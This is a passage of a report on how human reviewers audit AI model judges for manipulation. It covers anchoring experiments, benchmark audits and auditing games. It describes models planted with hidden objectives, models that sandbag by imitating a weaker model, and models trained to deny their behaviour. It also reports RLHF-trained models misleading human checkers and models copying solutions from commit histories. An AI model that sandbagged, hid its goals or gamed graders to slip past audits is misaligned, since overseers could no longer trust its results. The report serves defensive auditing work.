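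That experiment had 150 participants in Spain, none of them selected for legal expertise. Each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment of each case, written by the researchers but presented as an AI system's. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their judgement before seeing the assessment.

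| | Saw the AI's assessment first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Adopted the wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong assessment were right nearly twice as often as people who had. Once the first group saw it, their success rate fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and their remaining nine-point lead over the other group was not statistically significant. An auditor who asks reviewers for their own score before showing them the verdict therefore also has to keep that score and use it instead of any later revision.

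Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong assessment, and most of the others who got the case wrong chose "medium". An audit that counted disagreements would have recorded an objection from five people in six, but participants could be pulled towards the wrong assessment and still disagree with it, because it was at the opposite end of the scale from the right one. When a verdict is only one point too high, a reviewer who moves halfway towards it may well confirm it.

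Seeing the assessment also helped people when it was right, as the last row of the table shows. If the same holds for model judges, reviewers who see the verdicts will disagree less with both honest and manipulated judges. A buyer who measured baseline disagreement while reviewers could see the verdicts therefore can't compare that baseline with a later audit that hides them.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements to make the right answer obvious, and asked 260 Spanish speakers to rate guilt from 0 to 100. The wrong assessment still influenced their ratings. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had seen it rated the defendant's guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for people who had not.

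Agudo and colleagues also describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials depart from its assessment only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This could be because officials defer to the system, but the figures don't establish that, since an official might reasonably treat an 18% risk as high.

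*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to the buyer's problem. The 410 participants labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some participants worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

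People adopted the suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers graded the models against these labels, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. In an audit, reviewers' deference could likewise raise the judge's agreement rate, which the buyer would take as evidence that the judge is reliable. With suggestions, people felt more confident in their answers but did not work faster. On the New York excerpts, they spent an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

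Hiding the verdict can slow reviewers down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments with the labels in view, and later worked without them. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for the next 160 fragments. This is weak evidence that showing labels is harmless, because the sample was small and an overall agreement rate is a poor guide to how reviewers would treat wrong labels.

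Deference may also have lowered the rate of disputed verdicts in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, which was 4%. The researchers checked each result against the recorded verdict, so they presumably saw it while judging. In LongDS-Bench, where people could not see the verdicts, the rate was 7%, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show whether deference explains the gap.

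### Evidence without the verdict, and planted errors

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to decide whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

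The researchers tried ten forms of assistance. When raters saw the fact-checker's label, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Giving the uncertain sentences to raters with this evidence, and the rest to the fact-checker, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unassisted raters. But as the raters got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the leading forms of assistance hurt their performance.

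For the coat reply, this suggests showing the reviewer the returns policy but not the 7. Copying the whole arrangement would be a mistake, because people would see only verdicts the judge gave with low confidence, and someone who has rigged a judge may well have made it report high confidence.

Dietz and colleagues recommend checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting randomly flipped or misleading labels among the real ones and rewarding people who find them. They took the idea from vigilance checks in security work and report no trial of it. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests that the choice of planted errors matters. It included questions on which nearly everybody agrees, and participants failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. These questions could identify people who had not understood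 the task, but they did not show how strongly the suggestions influenced everyone else. For a buyer worried about one-point inflation, a 6 recorded as a 7 is therefore a better test than a 2 recorded as a 9.

Planted errors would also let the buyer estimate s instead of guessing it. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. The audit of 33 verdicts per supplier catches the favoured supplier 84% of the time if s is 70%, but only about a quarter of the time if s is 56%. If the reviewers work without seeing verdicts, the buyer can't plant errors by flipping verdicts and has to plant replies whose faults it already knows.

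### Experts who disagree with each other

Two careful reviewers who see only the reply and the rubric may still give different scores. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts use 21 criteria from four sets to rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a difference of three points on the scale counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

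Weighted kappa between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the criteria, with a median of 0.58. Kim cites a similar range from this study, 0.17 to 0.86, but those figures describe agreement between the experts and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model tended to agree more with the experts on criteria where the experts agreed more with each other (the correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67). A judge's low kappa may therefore reflect the criterion more than the judge.

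The experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (kappa 0.77) or questions that explore the other person's experience (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a response communicates an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). The buyer's rubric may well contain both kinds of criteria, such as "mentions who pays the postage" and "shows understanding for the customer". A manipulator would do best to inflate scores on the vaguer kind, because that is where an honest reviewer has the least ground for calling a 7 wrong.

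Using cheaper reviewers can make human review less reliable. The crowdworkers in the study were less reliable than the model judges, and their agreement with the experts correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' agreement with each other.

When a task has a definite answer, people can agree almost perfectly. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators who couldn't see the models' verdicts judged whether two entries referred to the same thing, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.902.

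Two reviewers can agree on most verdicts and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently assessed 60 test cases for an application built on a language model. They agreed on 83.3% of the cases, but their kappa was only 0.359. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is high when most cases get the same verdict, and these figures imply that it was about 74% here. The two evaluators' agreement was therefore only about 9 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 26.

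The choice of reviewer also changed how reliable the model judge looked. Its agreement with the first evaluator was moderate (kappa = 0.444), but its agreement with the second was little better than chance (kappa = 0.149), so a team that hired only one of them could have reached either conclusion.

Many validations use only one human reviewer. For *PrivacyBench* (2025), a single evaluator applied the automated judge's strict definition of a leaked secret to 100 conversations and agreed with the judge on 93. The paper describes the judge as slightly too cautious, which may be right, but without a second evaluator it is hard to know how many of the seven disagreements were the human's mistakes. Asking reviewers how sure they are may not help identify such mistakes, since the annotator in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) expressed high confidence in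 199 of 200 judgements.

The usual remedy is to have two people review each item independently and a third settle their disagreements. For detecting manipulation, though, reviewing more replies works better than assigning more reviewers to each. Suppose reviewers object to 34% of honest verdicts and 70% of altered ones, and their errors are independent. The buyer could have two people review each of 22 replies per supplier, count only the verdicts to which both object, and raise an alarm if there are at least nine. This catches the favoured supplier about 83% of the time but takes 44 reviews, while 33 single reviews do equally well. The buyer still needs some double reviews to find out how reliable its reviewers are.

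Reviewers' errors are not independent in practice. If people who are right 75.1% of the time made their errors independently, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an average of five or six people voted on each sentence, and the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. This suggests that people tend to get the same sentences wrong.

If reviewers disagreed as often as the experts in GDPval, an adjudicator would have many cases to settle. An adjudicator who reads the two reviewers' opinions before the reply is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees the verdict first. It seems sensible for adjudicators to score the reply before they read anything else, though this is an inference from the experiments on individual reviewers, which did not test it.

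### Preferences that people share with the judge

Human reviewers can easily find a model judge's bias when they don't share it. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen model compared literature reviews written by people and by language models. The experts ranked the human drafts first. For overall usefulness, the Qwen judge gave the human drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on the Elo scale, which summarises wins and losses as in chess. With a gap that large, reviewers would notice the bias after a few comparisons.

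Reviewers are less likely to recognise a wrong verdict when they and the judge like the same irrelevant thing. The coat reply may owe its extra point to its length and confident tone, and a reviewer may find it impressive for the same reasons. Checking 69 reviews per supplier is enough to detect a one-point inflation only if reviewers don't share the judge's taste. If they also add half a point for style, the measurable difference is only half a point, and the buyer needs about 275 reviews. If they add 0.8 points, the buyer needs about 1,700, which is more than the supplier's output for a day. If they add the full point, no sample is large enough. Hiding the verdict from reviewers doesn't help, because the preference is their own.

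*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can exploit people in this way. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In the study, people had between three and ten minutes to check each answer. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the same thing can happen whenever a model is trained on a score that rewards approval.

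In the later results from Jain and colleagues, people went wrong when they saw the AI's own argument for its answer, but not when they saw only the sources. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) offers a way to separate explanations that help people spot mistakes from those that merely persuade. In its human study, 19 students rated answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, some with the model's justification and some without, and no student saw the same problem both ways. A buyer could borrow this design by showing some reviewers the original reply and others a plain summary of it. If the original gets much higher scores, the reviewers are probably rewarding style.

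Dietz proposes a different division of work, in which people decide what information a good answer must contain and a model only searches the answers for it. An expert reads some of the systems' outputs, highlights passages or takes notes, and marks each piece of information as essential, desirable or something to avoid. Search evaluation has long called these pieces nuggets. The model then turns each note into a short question, such as "Who pays the postage?", which the expert can edit. Before committing to a nugget, the expert can see which passages the model would match to it. After the matching, the expert can check whether the resulting ranking of systems makes sense.

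Under this method, the coat reply would gain nothing from its length, because it doesn't say who pays. The method also reduces deference, since the model isn't allowed to propose a nugget and only helps word what a person has already written. Dietz recommends showing outputs in random order and hiding which system wrote them, so that experts don't favour a system they already like.

All of this is a prototype, and Dietz reports no trial with users and no measurement of what hiding the names achieves. Nuggets belong to a particular question, so they would suit the buyer's common requests, such as returns, better than unusual ones, and they are little help in judging whether a reply is polite. A model also still does the matching, and someone could manipulate it. But checking whether a reply mentions postage is much easier for a reviewer than deciding between a 6 and a 7.

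### Reviewers who use language models

A reviewer who is paid by the item has a reason to paste the reply into a chatbot and copy its score, which gives the buyer a second model's opinion instead of a human's. If reviewers would recognise 70% of altered verdicts on their own, but copy a model that makes the same mistake as the judge in 30% of reviews, s falls to 49%. The audit of 33 verdicts per supplier would then catch the favoured supplier about 7% of the time instead of 84%.

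Using different models doesn't make the reviewers independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label pairs of sentences by how one relates to the other, using three sets of items that many people had already labelled. Because the models made similar errors, all 32 together were worth only about two independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when measured by how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinions. The researchers estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise this second figure above about four.

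When a reviewer copies a chatbot's score, the harm depends on where the manipulation took place. If a supplier wrote its replies to get high scores from language models in general, the reviewer's chatbot is likely to overrate them too. If someone tampered with the buyer's rubric or the stored scores, a chatbot given the original rubric might well produce a different verdict from the recorded one, and the audit could still work.

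It is worse if the reviewer also pastes in the judge's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change the verdict of a model judge that can inspect the evidence itself. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with earlier scores. Telling the model to ignore such information is only a partial fix, because *Grounded but Not Immune* also reports that suppressing these changes can remove helpful corrections.

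Planted items might also help here. The buyer could include replies that popular models are known to misjudge and see which reviewers make the same mistakes. It could also ask reviewers to mark the sentence that justifies their score, although a chatbot can do that too. Neither suggestion has been tested in a trial.

### When an objection changes the judge's verdict

A reviewer can also influence the judge. A buyer might settle disagreements by sending the reviewer's objection back to the judge and asking it to reconsider. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested a version of this in financial auditing. Language models played a senior associate who had to estimate a figure in a company's accounts. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for bills that customers might not pay, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. After giving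 its estimate, the model received a message that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, without a reason or new evidence.

Wang tested how 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting responded to objections to their audit estimates, using 9,050 follow-ups, including controls. An objection from the partner in charge of the audit shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12, compared with a neutral request to confirm it. Objections from a colleague of equal rank, or from a reviewer at another firm, did so in seven. But when the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. The models changed their estimates mainly when the objection came from someone with no apparent stake in the result.

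The effect varied widely between models. Compared with the neutral request, the partner's objection moved GPT-6 Astra's estimate by about 1% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's, which was not significant. It moved the estimate from Google's Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, by 67% of the gap. Estimates from the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the more cautious figure, while those from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 moved in whichever direction the objection pointed.

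When the models changed their estimates, they usually derived the new figure from the case materials again and mentioned the objection less than half the time. Someone reading the record would see what looks like an independent second opinion that matches the reviewer's. In the buyer's audit, such a judge would appear to agree with its reviewers more often than it does. A dishonest reviewer could also change a verdict just by objecting to it, provided the judge's input gives no sign of the reviewer's interest in the outcome.

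The experiment is limited evidence about model judges because it used one fictional company and had no correct answers. It measured how far estimates moved, not whether they became less accurate. A model told that it is a junior member of an audit team may also defer more readily than one told to apply a rubric.

The buyer can avoid much of the problem by storing the judge's first verdict before the review begins and using only that verdict to calculate agreement. Wang also recommends logging every objection, allowing a change only when someone supplies new evidence, and ensuring that reviews can change a verdict in either direction. The models did respond to evidence when management's explanation came with three supporting documents, and most moved their first estimates 20 to 70% of the way towards management's figure. Wang suggests adding one instruction telling the model to treat an objection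 without evidence as a request for evidence, not as a reason to revise, but has not tested it.

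## What human audits have found and missed

Audits of three widely used benchmarks give some idea of how many faults human reviewers overlook, because more than one group checked the same problems. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test programming, and FrontierMath tests mathematics. All three grade answers with test programs or an answer key rather than a model judge, so the auditors looked for unfair tests, unclear questions and wrong answers. The faults they found seem to have been accidental.

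### Coding problems that three developers had approved

In the original SWE-bench benchmark, a model must fix a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. It receives the report and the code, but not the tests used to check its fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution.

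OpenAI used the most severe of each problem's three ratings, so a single developer's objection was enough to remove a problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the problems, and the company acknowledged that it was probably discarding some good ones. It chose 500 of the remaining problems, which became SWE-bench Verified.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 26 they checked for features that weren't in the description. One test called a function named get_annotation,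 a name not given in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody re-audited the other 362.

The first review, which removed about 1,160 problems, was still worth doing. If only half of those were faulty, and 16.4% of the problems it approved were faulty too, it would have caught about 87% of the faulty problems. But the ones it missed mattered more as models improved. If 16.4% of the problems are nearly impossible to pass honestly, a model can hardly score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

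The second audit examined only cases where a model had failed. Failures may lead somebody to discover that a test rejects good solutions, but passes rarely prompt anyone to check whether a test accepts bad ones. A buyer who examines only complaints about low scores would likewise miss inflated scores, because the suppliers who receive them have no reason to complain.

Reading the problems and tests also could not reveal that models had seen some of the solutions in training, however many engineers did the reading. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details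 of some original fixes.

### Two reviews of the same coding tasks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, partly because models seemed to have memorised less of it. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter analyzed the tasks, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

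The engineers were better at noticing tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. This was their most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The agents and the researcher reported it for 4.1%, or about 30. The difference matters to a buyer who worries about inflated scores, because such tests raise scores.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. If a tenth of those are also broken, the share of all tasks that the engineers would have found broken rises from 34% to about 40%. Because the engineers saw only flagged tasks, the audit also does not show how often they would call a sound task broken. If they knew that the filter had flagged every task they reviewed, they may have been more inclined to find fault.

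### Errors that expert mathematicians missed

The research institute Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Other reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors in about one in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) that it had originally estimated the benchmark's error rate at 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. To be cautious, it assumed an error rate of 10%.

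In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were right but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected set came out in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the earlier set of 350.

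These figures give a rough estimate of s, the probability that a reviewer recognises a fault. If a third of the problems in the 2024 subsample had fatal errors and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, they recognised about 15% of the faulty problems. The estimate rises to 21% if they found errors in 7%, and falls to 12% if they found errors in 5% and the true rate was 42%. The real value could be higher, because the set changed between 2024 and 2026 and some of the later corrections may have been minor, but it would still be well below the 70% in the examples about the buyer's suppliers.

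Random sampling did not help, because reviewers missed most of the problems in the sample. If reviewers recognise 15% of altered verdicts, auditing the buyer's judge takes about 2,000 reviews instead of 299, even by the simplest calculation.

The buyer's staff should do better than Epoch's reviewers, because a customer-service reply is much easier to review than research-level mathematics. But without the AI-assisted review, Epoch's 5% figure might well have gone uncorrected, since the people best qualified to question it had already checked the problems. That is a reason to measure s with planted errors before believing a low error rate.

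### Games with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults remain in these benchmarks, because the later reviewers may have missed some too. Auditing games avoid this problem because one group plants a fault in a model and another looks for it, so the organisers already know what the fault is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the first well-known game of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the model had learnt that these graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data all found the hidden objective,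 while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

The teams in this investigation could put any question to the model and had to explain its behaviour, while the buyer's human reviewers audit a fixed sample of verdicts and only have to say which are wrong. Reviewers might therefore correctly object to a favoured supplier's scores without knowing what caused them, and investigators who found the cause might still not know which past verdicts it affected.

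The buyer could use both methods. For example, it could send the judge the same reply twice, once under the favoured supplier's name and once under another name, and compare the scores. This test needs no human opinion of the reply's quality, so the 34% baseline disagreement doesn't affect it. It works only if the judge's input includes the supplier's name and the manipulation depends on that name. If the judge instead rewards a phrase that the supplier puts in its replies, changing the name will make no difference, and the investigator has to guess the phrase to test for it.

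A later game was harder, and the investigators did much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. The other three were harmless, though two of these had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. The earlier game included no harmless models, so its teams could not accuse one by mistake.

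A blue team of three or four people investigated the models for 160 person-hours, mostly by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimates of how likely it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more, with training allowed |
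|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on computer-security tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was right about only one model in five, fewer than it would have got on average by tossing a coin, although it had spent an average of 32 hours on each. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar.

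Cedar fooled the team because the red team had trained it to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, which made its mistakes look genuine. In one transcript, it had to count the musical instruments in a list and answered 8 instead of 11, with the confused counting typical of a weak model. A manipulated judge could be equally hard to spot if each inflated score resembles an ordinary misjudgement.

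In the second phase, the team caught Cedar by training it on a single correct example, after which its scores rose sharply. But the team also became less suspicious of Oak, which was sandbagging, and ended with two correct answers out of five. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak with time to run the same test on the security tasks. They also found that training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so this method also causes false alarms.

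The game involved one team and only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, so it can't provide a general detection rate. The red team was also allowed to train the models directly to deceive, which may make them harder to detect than models that become deceptive by accident. The game is therefore more relevant to people worried about deliberate manipulation.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used far more models but replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four models, and trained the resulting 56 models not to admit them. The investigator, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

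With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. It reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, but had more trouble with those that show up only in certain situations. For example, it recognised a model's unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

Adding summaries of longer conversations, which another auditing tool had flagged as strange or worrying, raised the second figure to 41 but lowered the first to 37. The summaries helped the agent find one fault but distracted it from another.

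Detection also depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when the model had learnt it from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less when the model had learnt from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the model had also had the stronger training against confessing. A detection rate for one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another. The buyer's planted errors have the same limitation, since they measure how well reviewers catch errors that somebody thought to plant.

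### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries to a model cannot examine it rigorously. Queries cover a tiny part of what a model might do, and auditors can't tell from a bad answer what caused it. With access to the parameters, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model works internally and retrain it to see what it can do. The researchers also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. To address the concern that this would expose trade secrets, they suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the developer's premises.

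In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. This seems to support giving auditors such access, but it does not show which of the two the team needed. The training data included documents describing the grader errors that the model had learnt to exploit. A buyer can't count on finding such documents, which are a bit like a manipulator's instructions.

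In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the agent's three best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts for unusual kinds of query, such as having the target continue a raw text or finish an answer the investigator had begun. None of these tools looked inside the target model. They raised the success rate from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Without the second model's help, the same kinds of query were no better than ordinary chat.

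Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but did worse than the best query-based tools. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced success across all the models to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A skilled person might get more out of the same tools, so these results are weak evidence that access to the parameters is useless.

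The sandbagging game also suggests that access helps only if investigators trust what they find. During the first phase, the blue team had a method for detecting deception from the models' internal activity. It correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, and relying on it would have led to somewhat better answers. But it also gave false alarms, partly because of the decoys' odd habits, and the team didn't trust it enough to use it much. Permission to train the models made the clearest difference, and someone who can only send queries doesn't have that access.

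The dispute matters more for explaining verdicts than for re-judging them. To re-judge a verdict, the buyer's reviewers need the replies, the recorded scores and the original rubric, but not the judge's parameters. But if they find that one supplier's scores are too high, the buyer will want to know whether someone changed the judge, and queries alone may not show that. If the judge belongs to an outside vendor, the buyer may also be unable to use the best query-based tools, because an ordinary chat service may not let customers write the start of the model's answer or send raw text.

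Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the buyer's version histories and logs, among other things. These records are probably more useful against a dishonest employee than the judge's parameters would be.

### Essay scoring in large exams

Exam boards have paired human and automated graders for much longer. On the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, a trained reader and a program called e-rater have both scored each essay, with a second person reading it if their scores differ too much. This is much more human review than the buyer could afford, since a person reads every essay rather than a sample.

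ETS, the organisation behind the test, has studied attempts to fool its scoring program, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues told writing experts how the program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers also scored the essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. One contributor repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times and received e-rater's top score.

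Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, later worked with several students to build a program that turns a few keywords into long, grammatical, meaningless essays. Automated graders gave some of these essays high marks. A human reader would notice the nonsense almost at once, so the rule about large score differences should catch these essays.

The same rule does little about small differences. If a candidate learns to add a few long words that earn half a point from the program, the two scores stay close and nobody reads the essay again. A buyer who set such a threshold at two points would likewise miss a one-point inflation, unless the reviewer also happened to be stricter than the judge.

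These attempts were all demonstrations, so they do not show how many real candidates try to fool the program or how many succeed. E-rater also scores measurable features of an essay rather than using a language model. A modern model judge is much less likely to give top marks to a text that repeats itself 37 times, but that means text that does fool it will probably look better to people too.

### Which faults people find

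People readily find faults that are visible in the item they are reading and too large to dispute, such as repeated paragraphs and nonsense essays. Tests that check less than the task requires are harder to see, but the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro found more of them than the agents did. Reviewers also do better when they know where to look. In the second audit of SWE-bench Verified, o3's repeated failures directed their attention.

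Human auditors often miss errors that they could recognise only by redoing the work, as the FrontierMath reviews suggest. They also miss faults that lie outside the item they are checking, such as a model's memory of the solutions, and faults that look like ordinary mistakes, such as Cedar's wrong answers. Someone carefully manipulating the buyer's judge would want faults that look like ordinary mistakes, such as a score of 7 for a reply that deserves 6.

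There appears to be no published case of a human audit catching someone who was manipulating an organisation's model judge in regular use. Such manipulation may be rare, audits may miss it, or companies that discover it may not disclose it. The TREC entry designed to score well with an automatic judge was a deliberate exploit, but researchers submitted it as a demonstration.

SWE-bench Pro is a case from real use, although it is graded by tests rather than a model judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. It had found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. This counts as manipulation by the systems under test, even if nobody intended it. Detecting it required looking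 at how the model had obtained its code, because the copied solution was correct and a reviewer who saw only the code would have had good reason to pass it.

The buyer could produce some of the missing data itself. It could ask a colleague to inflate one supplier's scores in a copy of the evaluation system during some weeks, leave them unchanged in others, and see whether the reviewers can identify the manipulated weeks. This would test the whole audit, including the sampling and the alarm rule, while planted errors test only the reviewers. A precise answer would take many weeks. If the audit caught eight manipulated weeks out of ten, the 95% interval for its detection power would run from about 44% to 97%.

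## Controlling who can change the judge

In 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, ran on altered instructions three times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) attributes the incidents to rogue employees or bad updates. Grok was answering the public, but a model judge gets its instructions in the same way. Anyone with write access, meaning permission to edit the file that holds those instructions, can change every later verdict with a few words.

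### What the buyer has to protect

The rubric is the obvious thing to lock, but a manipulator who can't touch it may get the same result by changing something else.

| Component | A small change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | One more exception to a criterion | Some replies keep a point they used to lose |
| Prompt and output format | Asking for the score before the reasons | Less accurate scores |
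| Worked examples | A new example in one supplier's style | The judge favours that style |
| Model version and settings | A switch to a cheaper version | Different errors on different kinds of question |
| Grading code and aggregation rules | A new default score for answers the code can't read | Averages move although the judge works as before |
| Stored verdicts | Higher scores written over the originals | The ranking changes without a new verdict |

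The judge's output format may need protection as well as its rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions. Four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions of a code-quality judge brought no lasting improvement. When the judge then had to give its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rise amounts to only five more matches out of 54 and most of the reference scores came from a model tuned to human scores. Still, someone could make a judge worse by putting the score before the reasons, without changing its criteria.

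### One rubric change from request to release

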